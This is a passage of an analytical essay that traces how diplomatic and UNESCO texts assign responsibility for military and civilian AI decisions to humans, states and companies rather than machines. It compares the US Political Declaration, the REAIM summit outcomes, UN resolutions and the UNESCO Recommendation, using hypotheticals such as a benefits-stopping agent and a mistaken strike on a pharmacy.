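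Reserved decisions might include any decision to stop someone's benefits. The office would say that it already complies, since a clerk approves every stop. The clause changes nothing unless it specifies what counts as a human decision. If a human decision requires 20 minutes with the file, one clerk can decide 24 cases in an eight-hour day, and the office needs 17 clerks for the work that one does now. The agency would lose much of the saving that was presumably its reason for buying the agent, so it has a strong reason to prefer a vaguer clause.

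If responsibility covers the system's whole life cycle, it extends to people who never saw the woman's file: the developer's engineers, the official who accepted an error rate of one in 200, and the manager who set the clerk's workload. This makes it harder to blame the clerk's click alone. But unless responsibility is assigned to individual people, it could spread so widely that nobody in particular has to answer, which is what Moyes feared from the military "system of control".

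What the woman can do with the clause depends on its legal force. A treaty binds the states that join it, but a private developer may have no duties under it until a state puts them into national law. A government can ignore a recommendation, and an appeal from scientists or campaigners binds nobody. If the clause is a recommendation or an appeal, the woman's lawyer may quote it, but her claim for the lost payments will have to rest on some other law.

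## From weapons to all military AI

The weapons principle covers decisions on the use of weapons systems, but armed forces also use AI to plan operations, sort intelligence and suggest targets. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the SIPRI yearbook, diplomatic talks between governments were mostly about autonomous weapons until 2023. Since then they have also covered decision support systems, which make recommendations to a person who then decides.

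Suppose an intelligence unit has software that ranks buildings by how likely they are to hold rockets. An analyst forwards the top 50 to a colonel, who approves strikes on 30 of them. One of the 30 is a pharmacy. If an autonomous weapon had hit it, people would worry that nobody had chosen it as a target. Here the colonel chose it, so it is easy to agree that the software is not responsible. As with the benefits clerk, it is much harder to say how much blame the colonel deserves, because the colonel may have had only two minutes for each building and no idea why the software ranked the pharmacy so high.

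When AI only gives advice, the statement that a machine cannot hold responsibility matters less than it does for weapons, and the other elements of a responsibility clause matter more. Since 2023, groups of governments have endorsed several texts about military AI in general, some of which omit the statement about machines.

### The American declaration

On 16 February 2023, American diplomats presented the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. According to a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the United States wanted non-binding good practice that would let militaries adopt AI with care, while many other states wanted a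 treaty on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) traced the declaration's motivation to the CCW expert talks.

The Political Declaration applies to far more than weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) goes paragraph by paragraph through the final text, which Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop. The paper explains that "military AI capabilities" includes battlefield decision support and the analysis of surveillance data, as well as payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion.

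Under the declaration, military use of AI "needs to be accountable", including through use during military operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Principle (d) of the GGE's list differs only in the position of "human", with "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The drafters very probably took the phrase from the GGE, where the United States had a delegation, although the declaration does not name the GGE and refers only to discussions "in other fora".

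The drafters left out the weapons principle itself, so the final declaration contains no statement that responsibility or accountability cannot pass to a machine. The American government probably did not object to the idea, because it had accepted the weapons principle in 2018 and 2019 and would endorse a stronger version in 2024. Perhaps the drafters thought that a human chain of command already excludes machines, though this is true only where such a chain of command exists.

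One of Steene and Jenks's examples is a program that helps to select officers for promotion. An army may deliberately build a preference into it, such as one for air defence specialists. Suppose the program also marks down officers who have taken parental leave, which nobody intended. A promotion board is not a military operation, so the phrase about the chain of command does not cover it. Under the declaration, the army should still "minimize unintended bias" and its use of the program should be accountable, but the declaration does not identify who must answer to an officer who missed a promotion.

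Accountability also requires someone to answer to, and under the declaration this is mainly the military itself. Developers should make their methods, data sources and documentation auditable by the state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks stress that this gives nobody outside the defence establishment a right to inspect them. If the unit's software led to the strike on the pharmacy, an audit could establish why, but the pharmacist's family would find out only if the army chose to tell them.

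States should also train people who use or approve AI, like the colonel, to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and agree with it without thinking. This would at least make it more likely that people who sign off on an AI's output have judged it for themselves.

Steene and Jenks also give the example of AI that monitors a space rocket during launch and destroys it if it goes off course. The AI reacts much faster than a person could, so a rule that people must make every decision would make such systems more dangerous. For a category as wide as military AI, it is therefore more sensible to require someone to answer for a system than to require someone to approve each thing it does.

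### From the February text to the November text

By late October 2023, eight months after the launch, the State Department had not announced any endorsements, according to the journal's note. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* reports that details of a revised version followed on 9 November.

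The February text had twelve sets of practices and the final *Political Declaration* has ten lettered measures. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* quoted several of the February guidelines at the time, so the main clauses can be set side by side:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Use "within a responsible human chain of command and control" | Unchanged |
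| Law | AI in armed conflict must comply with humanitarian law | All military use of AI must comply with applicable international law |
| Legal reviews | "Effective steps" to ensure that states "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps", without "only"; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of, and involvement in, all critical actions | No provision |
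| Senior officials | They "oversee" development | They "effectively and appropriately oversee" it |
| Life cycle | Measures apply "across the life cycle" | States implement them "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle" |
| Examples of what AI does | The list ends with "taking action" | The list ends with "generating recommendations" |

Some of these edits broaden the declaration, and others give governments more discretion. The new sentence on international law covers uses outside armed conflict, such as the promotion program. But an army that skips a stage of development can now argue that the stage was not "relevant".

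The small edit to the examples of AI changes how the declaration describes AI but not what it covers. If a machine only generates recommendations, a person has to act on them and can answer for the result, whereas a machine that takes action may not need that person. The November text still covers machines that act, because it also says that AI "could guide or change the behavior of an autonomous physical system".

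The biggest change is the removal of the nuclear passage. Under the February text, states were to maintain "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This reserved decision was broad because the word "informing" would cover a program used to tell a president whether missiles are on their way, as well as the order to launch. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it a cardinal proposal of the declaration. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already addressed the subject in a 2022 paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states, which SIPRI (2025) lists among the texts that deal with AI in nuclear forces.

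Steene and Jenks do not explain why the passage disappeared. Governments without nuclear weapons may have been reluctant to endorse a text that treats the use of such weapons as a "sovereign" decision. When REAIM revived the passage in 2024, its drafters added that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, so somebody had probably objected on these grounds. This explanation is a guess based on the wording.

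Endorsements grew quickly after the revision, reaching 47 later in November 2023, according to Defense and Munitions. China and Russia were not on the list that DailyAI published. Campaigners for a treaty had opposed the February version because they saw it as an attempt to undermine negotiations on binding rules. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

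### The Hague, 2023

REAIM began as a Dutch and South Korean initiative. Its summits bring governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, and each government decides afterwards whether to endorse the outcome. A government that dislikes a sentence can decline to sign, but it cannot block the text as it could in the CCW. This allows the texts to be bolder, but the most important military powers may not sign them.

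The first outcome was the REAIM Call to Action of February 2023. Its signatories "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI in the military domain. They promise to try, but do not assert that humans are always responsible. Like the American declaration from the same summit, the Call to Action does not exclude machines from responsibility.

In other respects, the Call to Action is franker than the texts that followed. It mentions worldwide concern about "the lack of clarity with regards to liability", a word that does not appear in the GGE's eleven principles. It also ties human oversight to "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", which apply to the colonel with 50 buildings to check. It observes that military decision-making is distributed among many people, so all stages of development, deployment and use need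 attention, but it does not connect this observation to its promise about responsibility. The analyst, the colonel and the programmers are all "humans", and it does not indicate which of them has to answer for the pharmacy.

According to the journal's note, 57 governments endorsed it. They included the United States, China and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. China's endorsement shows that it could accept, at least in this mild form, that humans must remain responsible for decisions made with military AI.

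### Seoul, 2024

The second summit produced the text closest to the weapons principle. Paragraph 9(c) of the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) states that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, "and responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines".

There is strong evidence that this came from Geneva. The phrase "transferred to machines" is the GGE's, and the United States and other governments took part in both processes. Neither the American declaration nor the Call to Action contains the claim about machines, so the GGE is the obvious source. Paragraph 19 of the Blueprint also acknowledges the GGE, but this proves little on its own, because the paragraph names several initiatives, including the American declaration, and does not link the GGE to 9(c).

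The drafters changed the claim in four ways as they borrowed it.

First, the claim that accountability cannot be transferred became a statement in its own right. In the GGE's weapons principle it was a reason: humans must retain responsibility *since* accountability cannot be transferred. The Blueprint replaces "since" with "and", so neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to a machine. This removes the unexplained step from accountability to responsibility, but it also removes the reason, however thin, that the GGE had offered for why humans must remain responsible.

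The word "never" is also new. It makes more sense to read it as a commitment that armed forces may not use machines to get rid of responsibility, whatever machines become, than as a claim about what machines are like. Such a claim would be a bold prediction, since it would cover machines that nobody has built. Even Porter, who thinks that only humans are responsible today, allows that this could change, and diplomats in Seoul were in no position to settle the question.

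The third change is from decisions to "use and effects". The weapons principle makes humans responsible for deciding to use a weapon, and the Blueprint also makes them responsible for what the AI application then does. Paragraph 3 of the Blueprint acknowledges that military AI brings "unforeseeable risks", so humans are responsible even for effects that nobody could have foreseen. Matthias and Sparrow think this cannot be justified, and the Blueprint does not answer them. Its word "humans" covers both governments and individuals such as the colonel. A government can decide as a matter of policy to answer for unforeseen effects, and the pharmacist's family would benefit if it did, but it may be unfair to put the same burden on the colonel.

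Finally, the scope widened from weapons to all "AI applications in the military domain". The Blueprint lists AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as examples that deserve particular attention. The Blueprint's 9(c) omits the GGE's sentence about the entire life cycle. However, the introduction includes a general commitment to responsible use throughout the life cycle, and 9(e) calls for "appropriate human involvement" in development, deployment and use.

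Paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint contains a weaker form of one phrase from Geneva. It refers to measures that relate to "human judgement and control over the use of force", much like the compromise wording in the CCW's draft of December 2025. That draft and 9(c) also share the verb "remain" and the pairing of responsibility with accountability. The Blueprint came out more than a year before the draft, so the weapons talks may have borrowed wording from REAIM in turn. The chair of the GGE was a Dutch ambassador and the Netherlands co-founded REAIM, which would have made this easy. But he was revising his text throughout this period, so the publication dates do not show who wrote the words first.

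The nuclear passage also returned in paragraph 5, worded almost identically to the American text of February 2023. The Blueprint is therefore the only REAIM text that reserves a decision for humans.

More than 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States but not China, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The commentary doesn't explain why China refused. China had accepted human responsibility in 2023, and it might have objected to any of the Blueprint's 19 other paragraphs, including the one on nuclear weapons, so its refusal is weak evidence about what it thought of 9(c).

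### A Coruña, 2026

In February 2026 the third summit, in Spain, adopted the REAIM Pathways to Action. The document drops the phrase "transferred to machines", used for the most prominent claim of 2024. That claim now appears only in brackets in paragraph 10, which recognises that "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms) bear legal and ethical responsibility".

The paragraph is less memorable but works better as a clause in an agreement. It still rules out transferring responsibility to machines, and it adds algorithms, which suits decision support, where there may be no machine in the ordinary sense. It also replaces "humans" with states and individuals, so the army can be held responsible for the strike on the pharmacy along with the colonel. The drafters may have taken this idea from the CCW's draft, which had named states, parties to armed conflict and individuals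 two months earlier. Accountability covers "both actions and omissions" throughout the life cycle. An official who never had the software tested on pharmacies could be accountable for that omission, even if they had left the ministry years before the strike.

Paragraph 10 also calls on its readers to avoid creating "accountability gaps". Later paragraphs propose ways to do it:

- Armed forces keep audit trails and report incidents.
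- They set out clear chains of command, "to ensure individual responsibility" for operations and for relevant functions across the life cycle.
- They consider digital forensics and clear procedures for investigating an operation afterwards.
- Governments appoint an official to coordinate the work, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

With these in place, an investigator could find out what the software had recommended, what the colonel saw on the screen and how long they looked at it. That would make it easier to tell a careless colonel from one whom the system had given little chance of deciding well. This solves the practical problem of evidence, but Matthias's gap remains if the records show that everyone acted with reasonable care.

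The phrase "States and individuals" covers an individual engineer but does not name the company that employs the engineer. Private firms build much of the software that armed forces use, and they could pay compensation. The Pathways invite industry to address design problems and take part in joint initiatives, but do not include firms among those who bear responsibility.

The Pathways are more specific about decision-support systems than the earlier texts. They say that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends on the context, the function and human factors "such as training and fatigue". They do not mention human control. The host's closing statement, *Exteriores clausura en A Coruna el mayor debate mundial* from Spain's Foreign Ministry, was firmer than the agreed text and referred to preserving "human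 responsibility and control at all times".

The nuclear passage is missing again. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why they would resist a legally binding agreement, which a REAIM expert commission recommended in 2025, but not why a non-binding sentence is absent, since the United States had proposed one in February 2023 and endorsed it in Seoul.

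Support for the Pathways was lower than for the earlier texts. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries present. Three weeks later RSIS counted 40. By July, the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45. It does not include Russia, the United States or China, and this is the first REAIM outcome that lacks both the United States and China.

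Dawn reports no official reason from Washington or Beijing. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves when their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Only Afina's explanation concerns the text's content, and it would apply to the list of national measures at least as much as to the clause on responsibility. None of these explanations suggests that a government stayed away because it wanted to hold machines responsible.

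### How the texts compare

The REAIM outcomes and the American declaration are all political commitments that no court can enforce. They differ on the other elements.

| Text | Exclusion of machines | Assignment to persons | Reserved decisions | Life-cycle scope | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Political Declaration*, final version | No | Human chain of command, in military operations | None | Measures at "relevant stages" | 47 (November 2023) |
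| REAIM Call to Action | No | Humans, for decisions | None | Attention to all stages, outside the responsibility clause | 57 |
| REAIM Blueprint | Yes, "never" | Humans, for use and effects | Use of nuclear weapons | General commitment, outside the responsibility clause | More than 60 |
| REAIM Pathways | Yes, in brackets | States and individuals | None | Within the responsibility clause | 45 (July 2026) |

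An army that had endorsed only the Blueprint could not blame the software for the strike on the pharmacy, but it could still blame only the colonel. Under the Pathways, it would have to consider its own part and the earlier decisions that led to the strike. The Blueprint therefore has the strongest wording about machines, but the Pathways, which has fewer supporters, assigns responsibility most usefully. The United States has endorsed only the Blueprint.

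### The General Assembly and the Paris declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. RSIS regards these as a way to bring ideas from REAIM to a broader audience. The clause about machines does not seem to have been among the most important of those ideas. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the 2025 resolution as largely procedural. The resolution urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and arranges a three-day meeting for them to exchange views. Klare mentions no clause on responsibility. The text could hardly be very specific, since it was meant for states at different stages. When the Dutch delegate introduced the draft, they noted that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national approaches,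 according to a United Nations transcript.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. A United Nations record lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is in neither group. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

The United States' *Explanation of vote* gives the American government's reasons for the switch. The government said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It saw the resolution as a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American soldiers, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It objected to the UN as a venue, but did not dispute that humans are responsible for what AI does. It boasted that the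 American military was the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI. The first of those five principles, adopted in 2020, is responsibility.

This reason does not apply to A Coruña, because REAIM is outside the UN and the same statement welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The American absence from the Pathways two months after the Assembly's vote must have had another cause, perhaps the quarrel with Europe that delegates described.

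In a separate 2025 resolution, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This closely resembles the decision that the American drafters had reserved for humans in February 2023. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. Some of these states had been willing to promise human control in texts they wrote or chose to endorse, but they would not accept it as a demand from a majority of other states.

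Two more texts from 2025 returned to weapons. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, reports that governments produced a Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems at the Paris summit that February. Judging by its title, the declaration covers weapons but not intelligence or planning, and it is about control, while the Blueprint is about responsibility. The 60 signatories HCSS mentions signed the summit's separate general statement on AI.

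The other is an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, proposed by Austria. It treats human involvement in using force as important "to ensure responsibility and accountability", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. This reverses the weapons principle, so that humans have to play a part or responsibility may be lost. Those who think a signature is not enough hold this view. The resolution passed with 156 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. A new resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

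The three-day meeting on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that American forces had already used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April. Participants worried that such systems speed up combat and leave less time for informed human judgement. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the meeting reached no consensus beyond a broad wish to continue talking. In October the UN announced a further initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

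## The UNESCO Recommendation and civilian AI

None of the military texts applies to a benefits office, a hospital or a bank. The closest civilian counterpart with worldwide support is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*. The General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states, adopted it in Paris in November 2021. All 193 members backed it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time and followed the negotiations as an observer.

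A UNESCO recommendation is a formal text in which member states agree on principles and ask one another to carry them out through their own laws and policies. It is weaker than a treaty because no state ratifies it and no court enforces it. States apply the AI recommendation "on a voluntary basis", a phrase Russia proposed, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Several other governments thought the phrase stated the obvious, but accepted it.

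Five of the Recommendation's paragraphs (26, 35, 36, 42 and 68) deal most directly with responsibility. Their wording here comes from UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which government experts settled on 25 June 2021 for the General Conference to adopt. They cover more than the weapons principle does:

| Element | Weapons principle | UNESCO Recommendation |
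|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of machines | Accountability cannot pass to machines | AI can never replace human responsibility (36); no legal personality for AI (68) |
| Assignment to persons | Humans, for decisions on use | Humans or legal persons (35, 68), according to their role (42) |
| Reserved decisions | None | Irreversible and life-and-death decisions (26), the latter "as a rule" (36) |
| Life-cycle scope | "Should be considered" | From research to the end of use (35, 42) |
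| Force | Political agreement among CCW states | Voluntary recommendation to UNESCO's members |

### A company may be the one that answers

Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". Under paragraph 68, which covers legislators, ultimate responsibility and accountability must similarly always lie with "natural or legal persons". Both paragraphs include legal entities, whereas the weapons principle refers only to *human* responsibility.

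This change suits civilian harm, where someone like the woman in the benefits office mostly needs her money back. After an unlawful killing in war, people also want a court to be able to try someone, and a company is a poor substitute for an individual defendant. The change has a drawback in civilian cases too, because an agency can pay compensation and still keep the manager who gave one clerk 400 cases a day.

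The public announcement of the Recommendation, as reposted in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, was less precise on this point. It assigned ultimate responsibility to "humans", so a reader would not have learned that a company could be held responsible.

Under paragraph 42, ethical responsibility and liability for decisions based even partly on an AI system should ultimately fall to AI actors, "corresponding to their role" in the system's life cycle. The Recommendation defines AI actors as anyone involved in at least one stage of that cycle, including programmers, businesses, universities and end-users. The cycle runs from research to the system's termination and includes trade and financing, so even an investor might count.

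Attributing responsibility by role offers some protection against the moral crumple zone, because a clerk with 72 seconds for each case should bear only a small share. But the woman may face three parties who each admit to part of the responsibility. Kiener would hold each of them fully responsible. Paragraph 42 does not specify whether the shares must add up to full responsibility.

It also does not resolve the problem raised by Matthias, who would conclude that nobody is responsible if the developer, the agency and the clerk all took reasonable care. A law can settle who pays in such a case, but it cannot make someone ethically responsible in the same way, and the paragraph covers both legal and ethical responsibility.

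Two other provisions may matter more to the woman in practice. Under paragraph 35, human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals, so the clerk should not be the only check on the agent. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and take their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct it.

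### Humans may give up control

The GGE argued for years about how much control people must keep over a weapon, but the weapons principle does not mention control. Under paragraph 36 of the Recommendation, people may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", and the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains theirs. But an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

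Under paragraph 36, people can cede control to a machine but remain responsible. This is close to Porter's view that the outcome remains attributable to people because they chose to delegate the task. Stop Killer Robots holds nearly the opposite view about weapons, that responsibility means little without meaningful control. The phrase "in limited contexts" in paragraph 36 is a concession to the campaigners, but a small one because the phrase is undefined. An agency that automated every decision to stop a benefit could reply that it had ceded control only in the context of benefits.

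The sentence is also an early example of wording that later appeared in military texts. It pairs responsibility with accountability and uses "never", as the REAIM Blueprint did in Seoul three years later. Both features are too common to show that the Blueprint's wording came from this sentence.

### Life-and-death decisions, "as a rule"

Paragraph 26 reserves some decisions for people. Where a decision may be a matter of life and death, or its impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", "final human determination should apply". The second category reaches well beyond medicine and policing. Stopping a benefit is easy to reverse on paper, but if the woman loses her home before the agency corrects its mistake, the effect is not. (The same paragraph opposes social scoring and mass surveillance.)

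Paragraph 36 adds: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions, but the Recommendation does not list any.

The words "as a rule" in the UNESCO Recommendation allow exceptions to its statement that life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems, and some exceptions are easy to defend. An implanted defibrillator whose software has learned to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm has seconds to deliver a shock. The patient may already be unconscious, and waiting for a doctor's approval could be fatal. The cardiologist made the important decision months earlier, when choosing to implant the device. But a hospital that lets software allocate its last ventilator because the staff are exhausted could also appeal to "as a rule". Doctors there have time to decide, and it is much less clear that they should be able to hand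 the decision over.

The two paragraphs do not fit together well. Paragraph 26 has no "as a rule", so the defibrillator seems to violate it, unless the cardiologist's earlier decision counts as the final human determination. If it does, then so does the hospital manager's decision to buy the ventilator software, and nearly every automated decision involves a human determination, since somebody always decided to install the system. To be useful, paragraph 26 needs a test for when a decision about a system can replace a decision about a person. One possible test is whether anyone could have decided the particular case in time. That would permit the defibrillator and rule out the ventilator software, but neither UNESCO's experts nor the governments included such a test.

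Nor does the paragraph specify how much attention a human determination requires. The clerk's 72 seconds would pass.

### No legal personality for AI

The first part of paragraph 68 requires that responsibility always lie with natural or legal persons. If a parliament made the benefits agent a legal person, the agent itself could meet that requirement. The second part closes this loophole with the provision that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". The word "existing" in paragraph 35 similarly rules out a new type of legal entity created to take the blame.

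Part of the worry is that people harmed by an AI system might not be fully compensated. Suppose the developer could register the agent as a legal person with $1,000 in its account. If the woman sued over her lost rent and won $3,000, she would collect only $1,000, and the developer and the agency would owe her nothing.

But the developer can do much the same thing without any change in the law by placing the agent in a subsidiary that has $1,000. Paragraph 68 does not prevent this, because a subsidiary is already a legal entity. To protect the woman, a state would need a rule requiring the subsidiary to carry insurance or the parent company to pay. Paragraph 68 does ask states to introduce or clarify liability rules, but only "where necessary".

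According to UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, governments had a strong consensus to keep the ban for a different reason, which was to uphold human oversight. This seems less convincing than the argument about money, because people oversee companies even though companies are legal persons. A law could let an AI system hold an insurance fund in its own name and still require a person to approve what the system does.

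Geingos records Japan's comment that it was important to keep discussion of legal personality for AI open, because there was no international consensus and the issue might be relevant in the future. Japan did not block the text.

The best case for leaving open the possibility of legal personhood for AI concerns agents with no organisation behind them, whose owners are dead or untraceable. If such an agent were a legal person with its own funds, a victim could sue it. But this helps only if somebody has paid into those funds, and the law could usually hold the payer directly liable. The argument is strongest when the payer has disappeared but the money remains. Such cases are possible but rare, and compulsory insurance might cover them without making the software a legal person.

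### How the wording changed

In March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts, who had begun drafting by late April (UNESCO, 2020). Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the group (Engineering News, *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*). The experts met online because of the pandemic and finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (UNESCO, 2020) in May. A public consultation then drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts' revised text of 7 September, the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2020), went to governments for written comments, and 48 member states replied. UNESCO's staff revised the draft using these replies in early 2021, and governments negotiated over the new version from April to June.

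| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | "responsibility should not be delegated to an AI system" | Sentence gone | Still absent |
| Ceding control | Humans may "have to share control" | Humans may "have to rely on" AI | Humans may "choose to rely on" AI |
| Life and death | No provision | "final human determination should apply" | Extended to irreversible decisions; "As a rule" sentence added |
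| Attribution | It "should always be possible" | It "must always be possible" | States "should ensure" that it is always possible |
| AI actors | Responsibility always ultimately attributable to them | Unchanged | "corresponding to their role" |
| Liability rules | Governments should introduce or clarify them | Unchanged in substance | States should do so "where necessary" |
| Accountability is for | AI's "decisions and behaviour" | AI's "outcomes and behaviour" | AI's "outcomes" and "functioning" |

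UNESCO's drafters came closest to the weapons principle in the sentence on delegation. The experts removed it themselves, before governments sent their written comments. They did not publish a reason, but they may have found it redundant given the statement that responsibility must always lie with a person.

Some of the later changes improved the text. Replacing "have to" with "choose" supports the claim about responsibility, because people who choose to rely on AI can more fairly answer for the result than people who have to. However, "choose" describes the official who bought the benefits agent better than the clerk who has to work with it. In paragraph 35, "must" became "should", but the September draft had left open who should make attribution possible, and in the June text it is the job of states. The change from "behaviour" to "functioning" is in the spirit of the GGE's principle against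 treating technology as a person.

Companies were treated more leniently. Under the September draft, states were to "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by everyone involved, including private companies. By June, states were to "engage" business enterprises so that they "play their respective roles". Geingos describes an intensive final discussion about how strongly to address business. Governments agreed not to weaken the passage too much, partly because they had already accepted Russia's "voluntary basis". Russia still registered a reservation about difficulties it might have in implementing parts of the text.

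The most important edits, which added "as a rule" and "corresponding to their role", have no known author. Both phrases entered the text after September 2020, so they could have come from a government or from UNESCO's own staff. Governments worked through more than 300 amendments to the paragraphs from 26 onwards, in over 40 hours of consultations. Geingos names governments mainly where they wanted a concern recorded, and she attributes neither phrase to anyone. No government asked her to note an objection to the sentence saying that AI can never replace human responsibility.

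### Did the idea come from Geneva?

The Recommendation's preamble cites many treaties, declarations and reports, but nothing from the weapons talks. The two expert drafts of 2020 do not cite the talks either, although the September draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. By June 2021, "security and policing" and "dual use" had replaced that word. Governments also turned down requests for more references to peace, security and stability because they thought the text already covered these subjects.

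The idea that human responsibility cannot be transferred to machines may have reached UNESCO indirectly, through the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel published *The Age of Digital Interdependence* in 2019, a year before UNESCO's experts began work. One of its recommendations, reproduced in Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, was that designers should make it possible for humans to be accountable for the use of autonomous systems. The recommendation continued, "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines."

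UNESCO's sentence in paragraph 36 has the same subject and construction, with "ceded" for "delegated", "AI systems" for "machines", and "as a rule" in front. Both expert drafts cite the Panel's report in the preamble, so UNESCO's drafters certainly knew of it, and borrowing is fairly likely. However, the sentence is in neither draft and appears only in the negotiated text. During the negotiations, governments cut the preamble's long lists, and the citation of the Panel moved to an annex of Geingos's report. The Recommendation still mentions the Panel once, in paragraph 77, for an idea about sharing data.

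Even if UNESCO did borrow the sentence, it differs from the weapons principle because it reserves a decision for humans. The Panel could have taken the sentence from the wider campaign against autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the Secretary-General who received the Panel's report, had called in November 2018 for a ban on machines that can take lives without human involvement.

The other route is Amandeep Gill, an Indian diplomat who chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018, when it wrote the weapons principle. He then helped lead the Panel's secretariat until August 2019. In 2020 he became one of UNESCO's 24 experts while also serving on the Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament, according to India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel*. He "helped secure" both the weapons recommendations and UNESCO's 2020 draft, according to his official United Nations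 biography, *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill* (2025).

Gill may have supplied the verb "delegated", which appears in the Panel's sentence and in the one that UNESCO's experts wrote in May 2020 and then dropped. He worked on both of those texts and on the GGE's. The GGE used "transferred", but Gill (2021), in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, summarises the weapons principle as "non-delegation of human responsibility".

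Several facts weaken this link. "Delegate" is an ordinary word for assigning a task. Gill was one of 24 experts and did not chair the group. If he did propose the sentence, his colleagues soon dropped it. His article discusses the GGE's principles in detail but does not present UNESCO's text as derived from them. He even argues that digital issues need not all be subject to the same principles and that forums can each discover theirs "in their own context", which one would not expect from someone carrying a principle from one forum to the next.

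UNESCO's experts could also have found the idea elsewhere. The European Group on Ethics had published its version in March 2018, and the expert drafts cite European Union, Council of Europe and OECD work on AI, as well as many private codes of ethics.

The link between the weapons principle and UNESCO's paragraphs on responsibility is therefore unproven. Dates and a shared drafter make it possible, but no citation supports it, and the paragraphs lack the principle's distinctive wording. The link from the Panel to the life-and-death sentence is better supported, though no document confirms it. Gill has remained in a position to spread the idea. In February 2026, UN News (2026) reported that he was still the Secretary-General's technology envoy and was presenting candidates for a new scientific panel on AI alongside Guterres.

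### What states have done with it

A state that took the Recommendation seriously would have plenty to do about its benefits office:

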